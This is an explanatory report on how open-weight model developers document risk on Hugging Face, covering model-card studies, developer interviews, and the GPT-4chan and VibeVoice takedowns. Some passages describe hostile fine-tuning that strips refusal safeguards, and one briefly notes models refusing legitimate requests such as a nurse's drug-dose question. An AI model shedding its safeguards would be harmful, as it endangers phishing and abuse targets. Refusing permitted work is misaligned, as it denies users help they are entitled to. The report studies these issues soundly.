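The number of cards probably overstates how many separate decisions developers made. A company that releases a model in six sizes can write one card and change only the numbers for each size. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, and if its engineers reused their text, those 96 cards may reflect only a handful of choices about what to say on safety. Longer cards also tend to have higher keyword counts, whatever they are about.

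The finding on downloads applies only among models that are already popular. Across the whole Hub, popular models have better cards. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39% of the top 100 cards but in 17.4% of all cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites another study that scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded. This may be partly because better cards increase downloads. When Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models whose cards they did not change.

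Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at benchmark scores, which bear more directly on whether developers neglect safety as they pursue capability. They studied 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024. After controlling for size, team, activity and other features, they found that models with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of having it.

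That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because only 8.7% of the 789 models (about 69) had any risk documentation and the team fitted more than 20 predictors. The result also doesn't show that developers traded safety for capability, since writing a paragraph about risks would not have lowered a model's score. Perhaps developers who compete for rank spend little time on the rest of the card.

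In the larger group of 7,092, developers who reported evaluation results had about 2.5 times the odds of also reporting risks, compared with those who didn't. This is consistent with some developers simply documenting their models more carefully than others. Developers of models trained on medical data were not clearly more likely than others to document risks, although a mistake by such a model could injure someone.

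### A warning and a usable safety statement

A model card can have a long risk section that contains little specific information. Chae and colleagues complain that developers often rely on broad disclaimers, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without saying what they tested or when the safeguards fail. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards, but in only 11.6% of such sections overall. Developers of popular models were also more likely to write a limitations section at all. Typical disclaimers were that a model was not intended for production or was not a diagnostic tool.

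Suppose Tarnwell puts this in the card for Tarn-30B:

> Tarn-30B may generate dangerous content. Please use it responsibly.

This is true of practically every language model. A hospital can't use it to choose between Tarn-30B and a rival, and no test result could prove it wrong. Tarnwell could instead have written:

> In February we sent Tarn-30B 400 English requests for phishing emails, and it refused 372. When we spread each request over several messages, it refused only 190. After we fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, it refused 6. We did not test other languages.

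A company that wants to build a customer-service bot on Tarn-30B would know from this statement to screen long conversations and to run its own tests before offering the bot in Polish. If Tarnwell published the 400 requests, another lab could repeat the test and might get a different answer. The statement is still Tarnwell's own account, and Tarnwell may have picked easy requests or left out a worse result, but the claim is specific enough for readers to check.

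Ranking cards by the number of keyword categories they match would wrongly put the vague warning above the detailed statement. The warning matches two of the twelve categories, CBRN and dangerous content, because it contains the word "dangerous", while the detailed statement matches only information security, through "phishing".

Grading how fully a card covers each topic is a better method. Mamirov and colleagues marked a topic as "detailed" if the card gave specific information, metrics or something a reader could act on, and as "mentioned only" if it made only general statements. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, usually in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only around 20% addressed interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers.

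The team then automated the grading. A program searched public documents about 50 open and closed models, and three language models voted on how fully the developers had covered each topic. Developers could earn 4 points per model for covering tests for deceptive behavior, or 200 in total, and they lost 148. They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. These totals include closed models, so the gaps are not limited to open-weight models.

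### Safeguards for models that anyone can modify

The last sentence of Tarnwell's detailed statement matters most for an open-weight model, because a refusal rate measured on the original weights describes only the model as Tarnwell shipped it. Developers almost never report how a model behaves after someone modifies it.

Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of technical safeguard that are especially relevant to open-weight models. In October 2025 they identified the ten organizations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a language or multimodal model that year, and took the most popular model family from each. They read technical reports as well as model cards, so details that a developer had put in a separate paper still counted. They also included image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes.

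| Safeguard | What the developer does | Language and multimodal families reporting it (of 10) | Image and video models reporting it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | Keeps harmful material out of the training data | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Modifies the model as an attacker might, then measures what it can do | 1 | 0 |
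| Staged deployment | Gives limited access before releasing the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance | Makes the model and its copies traceable, or its training verifiable | 0 | 0 |

The six families that mention data curation vary widely in how much they say about it. IBM gave it a dedicated section for Granite-3.3. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft wrote roughly a paragraph each for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4, while Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma3. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 didn't mention it. Six of ten may also be an overcount, because some of the longer descriptions concern safety training at a later stage. Casper and colleagues think that filtering the initial training data is likely to matter more than later safety training for resisting tampering, since it is harder to add dangerous knowledge to a model that never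 learned it.

No developer reported tamper-resistant training, which works poorly. Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defense, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Defenses that last longer tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable and fluent. A developer might reasonably decide that the available methods weaken the model too much for the protection they give.

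The missing tampering tests are harder to excuse, because a developer can try to break its own model before release even if it has no working defense. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and published a separate paper on it. There is still no standard procedure, and results vary with the fine-tuning data and settings, so two companies could run reasonable tests and get figures that can't be compared. But users would learn more from even a rough result than from the refusal rate of an unmodified model.

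Provenance methods are also immature. Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights to identify copies, but current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still requires too much computation for very large training runs. None of the reports described staged deployment, although its simplest forms, such as beta testing, need no new invention.

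The table leaves out some safety work because Casper and colleagues did not count separate filters for requests and answers, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released. They also warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer didn't use a safeguard, and that the table is not a scorecard. It records how much developers wrote about each safeguard, not whether the safeguard worked.

Among the image and video models, only the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety-related data curation, in one to three sentences each. None of the reports mentioned any of the other four safeguards. The paper's text refers to five image and video models, while its table lists six because Stable Video Diffusion appears only there, but the finding is nearly the same either way.

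Casper and colleagues chose these models because of known misuse, so they may not be typical of image and video models. According to research they cite, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Stable Diffusion report dates from 2021, before much of this misuse had happened. The HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video teams published their reports several years later and still mentioned none of the five safeguards.

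## How do developers decide what to write about risk?

Interviews help explain the gaps in developers' documentation. Some developers say they don't know how to test for the risks a model card is supposed to cover. Others could run the tests but expect the results to hurt them, or think somebody else should do the work.

### Seventeen interviews

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. They recruited through personal contacts, posts on LinkedIn and Discord, and direct messages to developers. On Hugging Face, they approached the developers of popular models. Fourteen of the 17 fine-tuned existing models, two trained foundation models, and one distilled large models into smaller ones. Six had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The study is therefore better evidence about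 people who adapt models than about the labs behind Qwen or Llama.

Each interview lasted 30 to 65 minutes and covered, among other things, how participants chose benchmarks and what they decided to disclose. The first author coded the transcripts, discussed the codes with the rest of the team, and grouped 131 themes into nine broader ones and then into three. The team did not calculate agreement between coders, which is normal for this method.

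Nine participants also let the team analyze their public documentation. The first author searched it for themes from the interviews, so the documents illustrate the findings more than they test them. To protect participants, the team removed names and reworded sentences that a search engine could trace, so outsiders can't check the excerpts against the original cards. All participants were in the US or the EU. They had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do.

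### What developers were unsure about

Earlier research on documentation mostly concerned models built for one narrow task inside one organization. It found that developers knew what to write but lacked time or support. Tang and colleagues argue that developers of generative models have a more basic problem. They are unsure what belongs in a model card, how to measure it and whose job it is.

Some participants doubted that the norms of responsible AI apply to open-source projects at all. One, who trained a foundation model in an academic group, had written extensively about ethical considerations but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another had removed content from the training data when its owners opted out, and had documented this and adversarial tests. Users said this was good but unnecessary.

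The same developer was unsure which risks anyone could measure. The model answered questions about images, and the team tested it for gender, race and age bias with FairFace, an established benchmark that was easy to add to the code. Other developers had used it too, so the results could be compared. The team did not report hallucinations, partly because the developer rarely saw companies use benchmarks for them, although such benchmarks cannot become common if every developer waits for others to use them first.

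A participant who fine-tuned models for research would pick whichever property was easiest to quantify, and considered bias and toxicity too hard because they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues reply that researchers have measured both across cultures. Such measurement is probably possible, then, but it may still be too hard for one person to do before uploading a model.

Choosing a test can be hard even when the developer knows exactly what the model is for. One participant built models that write stories and found no good benchmark for storytelling, so he gave each new version the same prompts and compared the results himself. He left the standard benchmarks off his model card because a mathematics score doesn't measure how well a model tells stories. That was sensible, although he could have published the prompts and a few of the stories. A participant from industry complained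 that some competitors reported only the more lenient of two scores on a test of following instructions, which made it difficult to present results fairly.

Participants also disagreed about who should report a problem when several people have worked on a model. One fine-tuner thought a model might treat men and women differently but did not report this, because the dataset and base model were public and somebody else might be testing for it. This reasoning is weak because fine-tuning can introduce new problems. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. Nobody could have learned this from the dataset or the parent model's card without running the fine-tuned model, which its developer is the first person able to do.

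### Developers who knew and chose not to say

Several of Tang and colleagues' interviews don't fit well with their description of uncertainty as the defining feature of this work. One startup developer of small, efficient models believed that benchmarks for bias and hallucinations existed and that measuring both was technically possible. The company had decided to work on efficiency first because that was what it could market. This developer also tested models much more thoroughly for paying customers, who wanted proof that a model worked in their critical use cases. Users of the open models got standard benchmarks and advice to check the quality again in their own applications.

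Another participant asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses" when they could praise the model's potential. He also assumed users already understood how unpredictable language models are.

Training data also carries legal risk. Some participants had trained on copyrighted material that they could use for research but not redistribute. They might publish the dataset's size but leave out details that could reveal a violation. One industry developer worried that competitors would use a published dataset to build a rival product, and said the company had withdrawn datasets after realizing that others could make money from them. Another needed a vice president's approval to publish any dataset. Withholding data or details about it disadvantages people who build on the model. In the survey reported in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues,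 2025), 96% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check what was in a model's original training data.

Under the codebook above, these are value tradeoffs. The developers gave up openness about data to reduce their legal exposure, or put off bias tests to move faster in a market. But a coder who read only the cards would not find any tradeoffs to mark, because none of the developers had a reason to record what they gave up.

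A second set of interviews supports this less charitable reading. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues spoke to ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). One said evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they did not want to look bad.

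The team also scored 186 reports that developers had published with their open and closed models, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Environmental reporting averaged 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers must still have known how to measure electricity use, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the fall. Changes in the mix of companies may explain part of it, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

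Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention in these reports. Interviewees explained that offensive output threatens a company's reputation and is easier to define than bias. Developers may therefore write more about risks to their reputation than about the most harmful risks.

### Teams that wrote detailed risk sections

Some developers in the Tang study produced much better documentation, usually because it was somebody's job. The team behind the image model had help from its organization's ethics team, which tried to make the model generate offensive content and helped write the card's section on bias and risks, the only section not written by developers.

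One of the documents Tang and colleagues analyzed shows what such support can achieve. The developers showed a model pictures of people and asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each person, then compared the texts across gender and race. They published accuracy figures by gender, race and age, and described what happened when testers pushed the model toward harmful answers. They also warned that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked, which is information a hospital could act on.

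A single committed person can also affect what a group documents. In an academic group that trained a foundation model, one member took responsibility for climate impact, and the group documented the model's environmental effects systematically. The group also assigned people to work on languages with little training data, and its documentation named language families that were still underrepresented. But it had no dedicated safety team. Members looked for hallucinations by chatting with the model and could not say how often they occurred, so they wrote a general warning not to rely on the output. The group wrote more carefully about the problems that somebody had the time and training to study.

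These cases make it harder to infer a developer's values from its model cards. A company may publish a detailed risk section because it employs an ethics team, even if the engineers who chose the training data never read it. People who were worried about a risk may also have described it vaguely because they did not know how to measure it.

### A deepfake project that could not control its users

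Developers' beliefs about responsibility also affect what they write and do about risk. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied these beliefs in a project that makes free face-swapping software. The misuse of such software was well known, and a 2019 study they cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The researchers interviewed eleven contributors and users, all men, after a project leader posted an invitation in the project's chat server, and observed discussions there and on GitHub. They chose the project because it was unusually willing to take a public position on ethics, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most developers of similar tools.

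Project leaders said they couldn't restrict how people used the software because it was open source. They were referring to Freedom 0, the free software movement's term for the right to run a program for any purpose. The project's license, the GNU General Public License, guarantees this right and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to pass it on. But one of the leaders who lamented this lack of control had helped choose the license. Changing it later would have required the consent of many contributors, some of them anonymous, so by then the leaders could do little to restrict use.

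The developers had considered adding a filter against pornography or a watermark to mark videos as fake. Most thought this pointless because anyone could delete the code. One leader argued more convincingly that users would switch to a copy without the filter and so leave a community whose moderators discouraged abuse. One participant disagreed with the majority and pointed out that people who want to make such videos mostly care about the result, not how the software works. A filter would stop many of them, even if a good programmer could remove it.

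Several participants also argued that deepfakes were inevitable. They said the original algorithm was already public, other programs did the same thing, and one person's departure would change nothing. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. Others compared the software to paint or to Photoshop and put all the responsibility on the user.

The argument from inevitability conflicts with the project leaders' pride in making a difference. One said he aimed to take a field reserved for academics and make it as accessible as possible. If the project lets more people make deepfakes, some of them will be abusers, and their victims would have been better off without the project. The leaders could still argue that the artistic and educational uses outweigh this harm, but they would have to defend that claim separately.

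The leaders still tried to discourage harm. They published a statement against unethical uses, banned pornographic content from their forums, refused to help anyone who wanted to make it, and expelled people who asked. Users needed a lot of help with the software, so refusing it had some effect, but not on people who kept their purpose to themselves. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and chose not to act because the reports helped him fix bugs.

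The developers' motives were mixed. Many participants cared about consent, and some asked themselves what their mother or grandmother would think. But Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the public statements were a response to these restrictions, and that he had adopted a code of conduct partly because GitHub required one before it would remove the login page. Someone who read only the repository would see a principled statement but not the pressure behind it.

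### What carries over to model weights

The belief that safeguards are pointless because users can remove them applies at least as well to open weights. The counterargument that removal takes some effort and will deter some people also applies, but it is weaker on the Hub, where "uncensored" versions are easy to find.

Developers in the newer interviews expressed similar views of responsibility. The developer of storytelling models told Tang and colleagues that he wanted a broad license under which the owner accepts no responsibility for what users do, and that documentation "doesn't prevent any risk." Another participant's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card. Chae and colleagues point out that cards can pass on information but can't allocate responsibility between the original developer and those who build on the model.

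The argument from inevitability applies better to some releases than to others. A hobbyist who compresses a public model to run on a laptop can fairly say that others would have done the same within days. This is harder for a company to claim when it publishes the most capable open-weight model so far, because few organizations could produce a substitute.

Refusing technical help probably matters much less for language models than for the deepfake software, which took a good deal of manual work to set up. A user can load most models from the Hub with a few lines of standard code. If Tarnwell's staff ignored a question about phishing in the discussion tab, the user could ask Tarn-30B the same question.

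Outsiders can also find problems in open source code by reading it, which they can't do with weights. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how software is built, which outsiders can find and fix, from harms that come from how people use it, which openness does little to prevent. One participant recalled a closed deepfake program that secretly used its customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. If the program had been open, somebody could have found the mining code by reading it. A bias can't be found by reading a model's billions of weights, so outsiders have to test for it, and without the training data they may not know where to look. The developer's own account of risks is therefore more important for a model than for an ordinary program.

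### The case for short model cards

Developers who keep their model cards short have good reasons. One participant in the Tang study found long cards slow to read and preferred to experiment with the model. The storytelling developer's users went straight to Discord to ask him what the model did. An interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole card in advance, since some consult documentation only when they run into a problem. Another interviewee said that cards were uninformative because they were hard to write. Hugging Face's user research, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

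Users also ask mostly about things other than risk. *From Release to Adoption* (2025), a study of the problems developers meet when they reuse models, counted 115 problems with information and documentation. Of these, 61 were requests for guidance, such as how to use a feature with one's own model or run the software on particular hardware. A developer with a free hour might well help more people by writing installation instructions than by writing about bias.

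But these requests are a poor measure of what users need to know, because they leave out problems that users don't notice. A hiring tool that ranks women lower still produces a plausible list of candidates, so its user has no reason to ask for help, as they would after seeing an error message during a failed installation.

People who build products on other developers' models do complain when information on risk is missing. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 of them and surveyed 86. Respondents rated poor documentation, meaning missing or incomplete records of how a model might fail, and a shortage of staff as their joint biggest challenges. But the study also gives the skeptics some support, because some of the people who complain about missing records might not have read them had they been available. Few interviewees described studying a model's risks before choosing it, and some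 relied on the supplier's reputation. One said that many people choose Meta and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

Organizations that reuse a fine-tuned model have a more pressing need to know what the supplier changed and what it has already checked. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety training, describes these organizations as choosing whether to deploy, block or patch the model, often without a full account of how the supplier trained it. The researchers chose their test models partly by reading model cards, some of which had no safety notes. Organizations can run their own tests, but they will test more efficiently if they have this information from the supplier.

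Outside evaluators need model cards and reports for facts they can't measure. They can test a downloaded model for bias themselves, but they can't work out from the weights how many people labeled the training data, in which countries, or what the developer removed before training. Casper and colleagues depended on such documents for their survey of safeguards. A developer who judges a risk section by the number of comments it receives will overlook these readers, because they seldom comment.

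A useful card also doesn't have to be long. The 18 popular cards that *Learning From the Best* examines closely have a median length of about 1,040 words, and Tarnwell's statement about phishing emails is 44 words long.

The writing also takes little time. The cards that Liang and colleagues added in their download experiment took about 40 minutes each, although a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote them. Testing takes more resources. To write those 44 words, Tarnwell had to send the model 1,200 requests and fine-tune it once, which a company can easily afford but a student with a borrowed graphics card may not be able to. The student can still take a few seconds to write "I have not tested this model for safety," so that the next developer knows the tests remain to be done.

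## What is disputed in public threads, and when does a dispute change a release?

Most people who post in a model's discussion tab want permission to download the model or help running it. Few argue about safety, at least in a sample of 662 threads that researchers read by hand. But the number of threads doesn't reliably show which disputes change a release. A model that imitated users of the message board 4chan drew one heated thread and a lot of criticism on Twitter, and its host disabled it within weeks. Microsoft removed the code for a speech model because of misuse that it says it discovered itself.

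### What 662 threads were about

To choose models for *When Models Meet Users*, six researchers took the 30 most liked, most downloaded and trending models under each of 24 task labels. Removing duplicates left 1,280 models, but only 60 had at least 50 threads started by users. The researchers inspected these and kept 38, of which 21 were general language models and 17 could also handle images, audio or video. The 38 models had 4,250 threads. The researchers discarded very short posts and threads containing only images, then drew 662 threads at random from the remaining 3,630.

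Two annotators read the threads in batches and could give one thread several labels. They revised their categories after the first 200, then labeled the other 462 independently and reached a kappa of 0.87. That kappa covers all 58 topics together, so agreement on the rarest topics could be much lower.

The annotators assigned 781 labels in all. The ones closest to openness, capability and safety are below.

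| Topic | Labels |
|---|---|
| Permission to download a gated model | 85 |
| Requests for a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing a model | 47 |
| Training data | 7 |
| License terms | 5 |
| Quality of the output | 53 |
| Reproducing a published benchmark score | 7 |
| Bias or unfairness | 2 |
| Content moderation | 2 |

The study groups requests for permission, requests for DOIs and license questions under "access and licensing", which received 137 labels. "Bias and moderation" received four. Most of the 137 labels don't mark a dispute, so the gap doesn't show that users care more about openness than about safety. People who ask for a DOI want to cite the model in a paper. Most of the threads about permission come from people asking Meta or another developer for access to a gated model, and only five threads concern what the license allows.

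The total also depends heavily on Meta. Its Llama models, which require an application before download, made up seven of the 21 language models and accounted for most of the access and DOI threads. If Meta had dropped that requirement, the count would have fallen sharply without any change in how much users value openness.

Users do argue about capability. About half of the 12 threads on benchmarks came from people who could not reproduce a published score, such as one who got 66.64 instead of 68.4. Another user accused Alibaba of training Qwen3 so heavily on coding and mathematics that it had less broad knowledge than a smaller, older Qwen model. If true, this would be a tradeoff between two kinds of capability, which a codebook with a single code for capability could not record.

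The team also recorded whether each comment was positive, negative or neutral, and found eight times as many likes as dislikes for DeepSeek. They suggest that its openness may be one reason, along with strong performance and low cost. The evidence is weak, because the whole sample contained only 18 likes and 17 dislikes. Annotators marked a comment as neutral unless the writer explicitly expressed a feeling.

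### Why the sample is too small for rare disputes

The team chose its sample size with a standard formula. The formula first gives the number of threads needed, from an unlimited supply, to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95% of a normal distribution. The two 0.5s assume a topic that comes up in half of all threads, which is the hardest share to estimate. Because there were only 2,383 usable threads about language models, a correction lowers the number:

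384.16 / (1 + 383.16 / 2,383) ≈ 331

The same formula gives a sample size of 294 for the 1,247 threads about multimodal models, but the team also drew 331 of these to compare groups of equal size.

A sample of 331 language-model threads is large enough to estimate how often common topics come up. Requests for permission came up in 69 of them, so they probably come up in 17% to 25% of all 2,383. Bias and moderation came up in three, or 0.9%. A five-point margin of error is too wide to be useful for a share that small, because the range would run from below zero to almost 6%.

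An exact calculation gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 2.6% for the true share, so there could be as few as five of these threads among the 2,383, or as many as sixty. If the true share were 0.2%, about one sample in forty would contain three or more such threads, and if it were 2.6%, about one in forty would contain three or fewer. To estimate a share of around 1% to within half a point, the team would have had to read about 930 of the 2,383 threads.

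The team excluded models whose threads were mainly non-technical or political, giving as an example r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. This makes sense in a study of how people use models, but it removes some of the threads in which users are most likely to argue about values. Even a larger sample chosen the same way therefore couldn't be used to measure how much conflict over values there is on the Hub.

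Disputes also tend to concentrate on a few models. One image-editing model accounted for 31 of the 53 labels on output quality. If disputes about safety are equally concentrated, a random sample from 38 popular models will probably miss them, and a researcher would do better to start from releases known to have been restricted.

### Complaints about gates and refusals

Safety comes up indirectly in these threads, when users run into a restriction. One user wrote that a developer had rejected their application without giving a reason. The form had asked only for a name and affiliation, so the applicant suspected that either their name or the description "independent researcher" was the cause. Another had waited four days for a reply. A third, who was used to getting permission within two hours, had been waiting three days for Llama 4.

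None of these users mentions safety, and the developer may not have had it in mind either, but the threads do show a drawback of restricting access. If a form asks for a name and an affiliation, reviewers can judge applicants by little except whether they recognize the institution. This puts people without an institution at a disadvantage and does little to identify someone who lies.

Over-refusal barely appears in the sample. Two threads received the content moderation label, which the team uses mainly for complaints that a model is too restrictive, for example because it blocks mildly sensitive material. Refusals may still annoy many more people, since those who dislike them can often download an "uncensored" version of the model instead of complaining. Annotators may also have filed some complaints about refusals under output quality, which is where they would go under the codebook described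 earlier.

These threads give one-sided evidence about safeguards. A nurse who is refused an answer about drug doses has a reason to post, but a fraudster who gets a good phishing email has a reason to keep quiet. People protected by a gate or a refusal don't know it. A developer who used discussion threads to decide how strict to be would hear mostly from people who want fewer restrictions.

### GPT-4chan: a gate, then a ban

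On June 3, 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had made. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, he had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on posts from a 4chan board where many users express racist and other hateful views. He then used the model to run bots that posed as people on the board and posted more than 30,000 messages in a few days. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, with a model card that warned of offensive output and strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

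The user KCramer opened the model's first discussion thread, *Decision to Post*. KCramer accepted that someone might train and test such a model, but objected to letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, was more worried that anyone could download it. She pointed out that medical researchers share sensitive datasets through a registration system, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement, and asked for a similar system for the model.

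Kilcher replied that the Hub only stored the model and was the wrong place for this discussion. He asked for a concrete harm that the model made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. This resembles the face-swapping developers' argument that the harm was inevitable. But the finished model saved others the work of fine-tuning, and Kilcher conceded on Twitter that the effect of releasing more information "is never exactly zero", though he doubted it was significant. His critics had no documented case of someone else misusing the weights, but they could hardly have expected to find one within days.

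Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then wrote in KCramer's thread that the experiment with the bots was "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said the company had decided, after much internal debate, to keep the weights available because the card and video warned about the model and the page's widget for trying it was off. He also thought researchers could learn from the model, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs.

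The last argument was weak. The Gradient pointed out that all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so training GPT-J on random text would probably have raised its score too. Another user in the thread found a more serious problem with the company's reasoning. Turning off the widget stopped visitors from generating one message at a time, but the danger was that someone would download the model and generate thousands, as Kilcher already had. This user and several others asked Hugging Face to disable the model until the company could restrict access.

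Hugging Face had already been working on gated access. It rushed the feature out, turned it on for GPT-4chan and thanked people in the thread for their feedback. This is unusually good evidence that a public dispute changed a release, because Hugging Face credited the criticism in the same thread where users made it. But the thread was only part of the pressure, and the argument on Twitter was much larger. Since the feature was already in development, the dispute may have affected when it launched more than whether it was built.

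Soon afterward, the company disabled the model altogether. The notice on the model's page lists using it to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that prohibit bots as misuse, but does not explain why the new gate was no longer enough. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. A user in the thread had also copied the code and other files to GitHub and the weights to the Internet Archive, and posted both links for someone who could no longer access them.

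Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when gating was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, thought that "we probably should have asked him to delay". A delay would have done more than the later ban, because no copies would have existed yet. This missed chance is publicly known only because Tunstall mentioned it on Twitter.

On June 21, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan bots on 4chan. Hugging Face had no control over that deployment and could only decide whether other people could download the model from its site.

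The ban did not cover every model of this kind. In August 2026 the Hub listed frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a new version of the same idea built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its developer reviews each request and grants access only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy it can verify. This is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for in 2022. After her criticism, she received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Such abuse probably keeps some people from objecting in public, so the lack of a dispute about a model is weak evidence that nobody was worried about it.

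### VibeVoice: Microsoft removes the code and keeps the weights

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech model, on August 25, 2025. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft wrote on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code because responsible use of AI was one of its guiding principles.

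The notice gives no examples. The project page lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation as possible misuses of realistic speech, so the cases were probably deepfakes, but a reader can't tell how many Microsoft had found or how serious they were. Microsoft also doesn't mention any outside complaints. If users or victims objected, they may have done so privately, and someone who looked only for public disputes would have missed this case.

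Microsoft took down its VibeVoice code but left the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version available, so the removal was narrower than the notice might suggest. Its GitHub page still links to those weights and lists only the online demo as disabled. In August 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* repository was still on Hugging Face, with instructions for loading the model. The removal made the model harder to run for people who relied on Microsoft's code and had not saved it, but anyone with a copy could continue as before, using weights from Microsoft's account.

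The notice has also changed. A copy of the project on another GitHub account preserves an earlier wording, in which Microsoft (2025) had "disabled this repo until we are confident" about its future use. That wording described the measure as temporary and applied it to the whole repository. The current version refers only to the speech-generation code and includes no commitment to restore it. Both versions are dated September 5, but the copy also includes a news item from December 9, so Microsoft probably changed the text at least three months after the date on the notice. Today's notice therefore probably does not show how the company explained its decision in September.

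The misuse may have affected how Microsoft released its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December. Users could not supply a recording of somebody's voice for the model to imitate. Instead, Microsoft provided a set of encoded voices and asked anyone who needed a different one to contact the team. It said this would reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the first words play sooner. Speed alone could justify the restriction, but Microsoft lists the deepfake risk first, and it had withdrawn code over misuse three months earlier.

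Hugging Face restricted someone else's model after public criticism, while Microsoft restricted its own and described the problem only in general terms. In both cases, determined people could still get the model.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face revised its content policy a year after GPT-4chan. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how others represent their identity. The company also said it preferred to let users and repository owners settle conflicts in open discussion and would intervene "only when necessary".

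Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists forbidden material, including sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without the subject's consent, and other people's private information. Users also may not upload malware or offer rewards for likes. These rules would suit almost any website that hosts files.

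One AI-specific clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's index describes this as a duty on Australian users. It applies before upload and concerns what a model could produce, so a developer would have to test or filter a model to be sure of complying. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against content outside the listed categories if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas's *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. This flexibility is useful for a host that can't predict another model like GPT-4chan, but developers can't know in advance everything that might get a model removed.

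Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. The site then opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, whereas a report about a comment goes to the company's moderators. Public reports let researchers see the accusation and any reply. They are less suitable for a woman who finds a model that generates sexual images of her, because a public report would draw more attention to it. Victims may therefore be least willing to report publicly when the personal harm is most serious.

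Besides removal, the measures in the content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, include asking for changes, lowering a model's ranking and adding a warning tag. For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also mentions asking the owner to gate the repository or make it private.

| Measure | Effect | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for changes | The owner may edit the card or files | Download the model as before |
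| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning first | Click through and download it |
| Lower ranking | Fewer people come across the model | Download it from a direct link |
| Gated access | Users identify themselves and may need approval | Download it once approved, and pass on copies |
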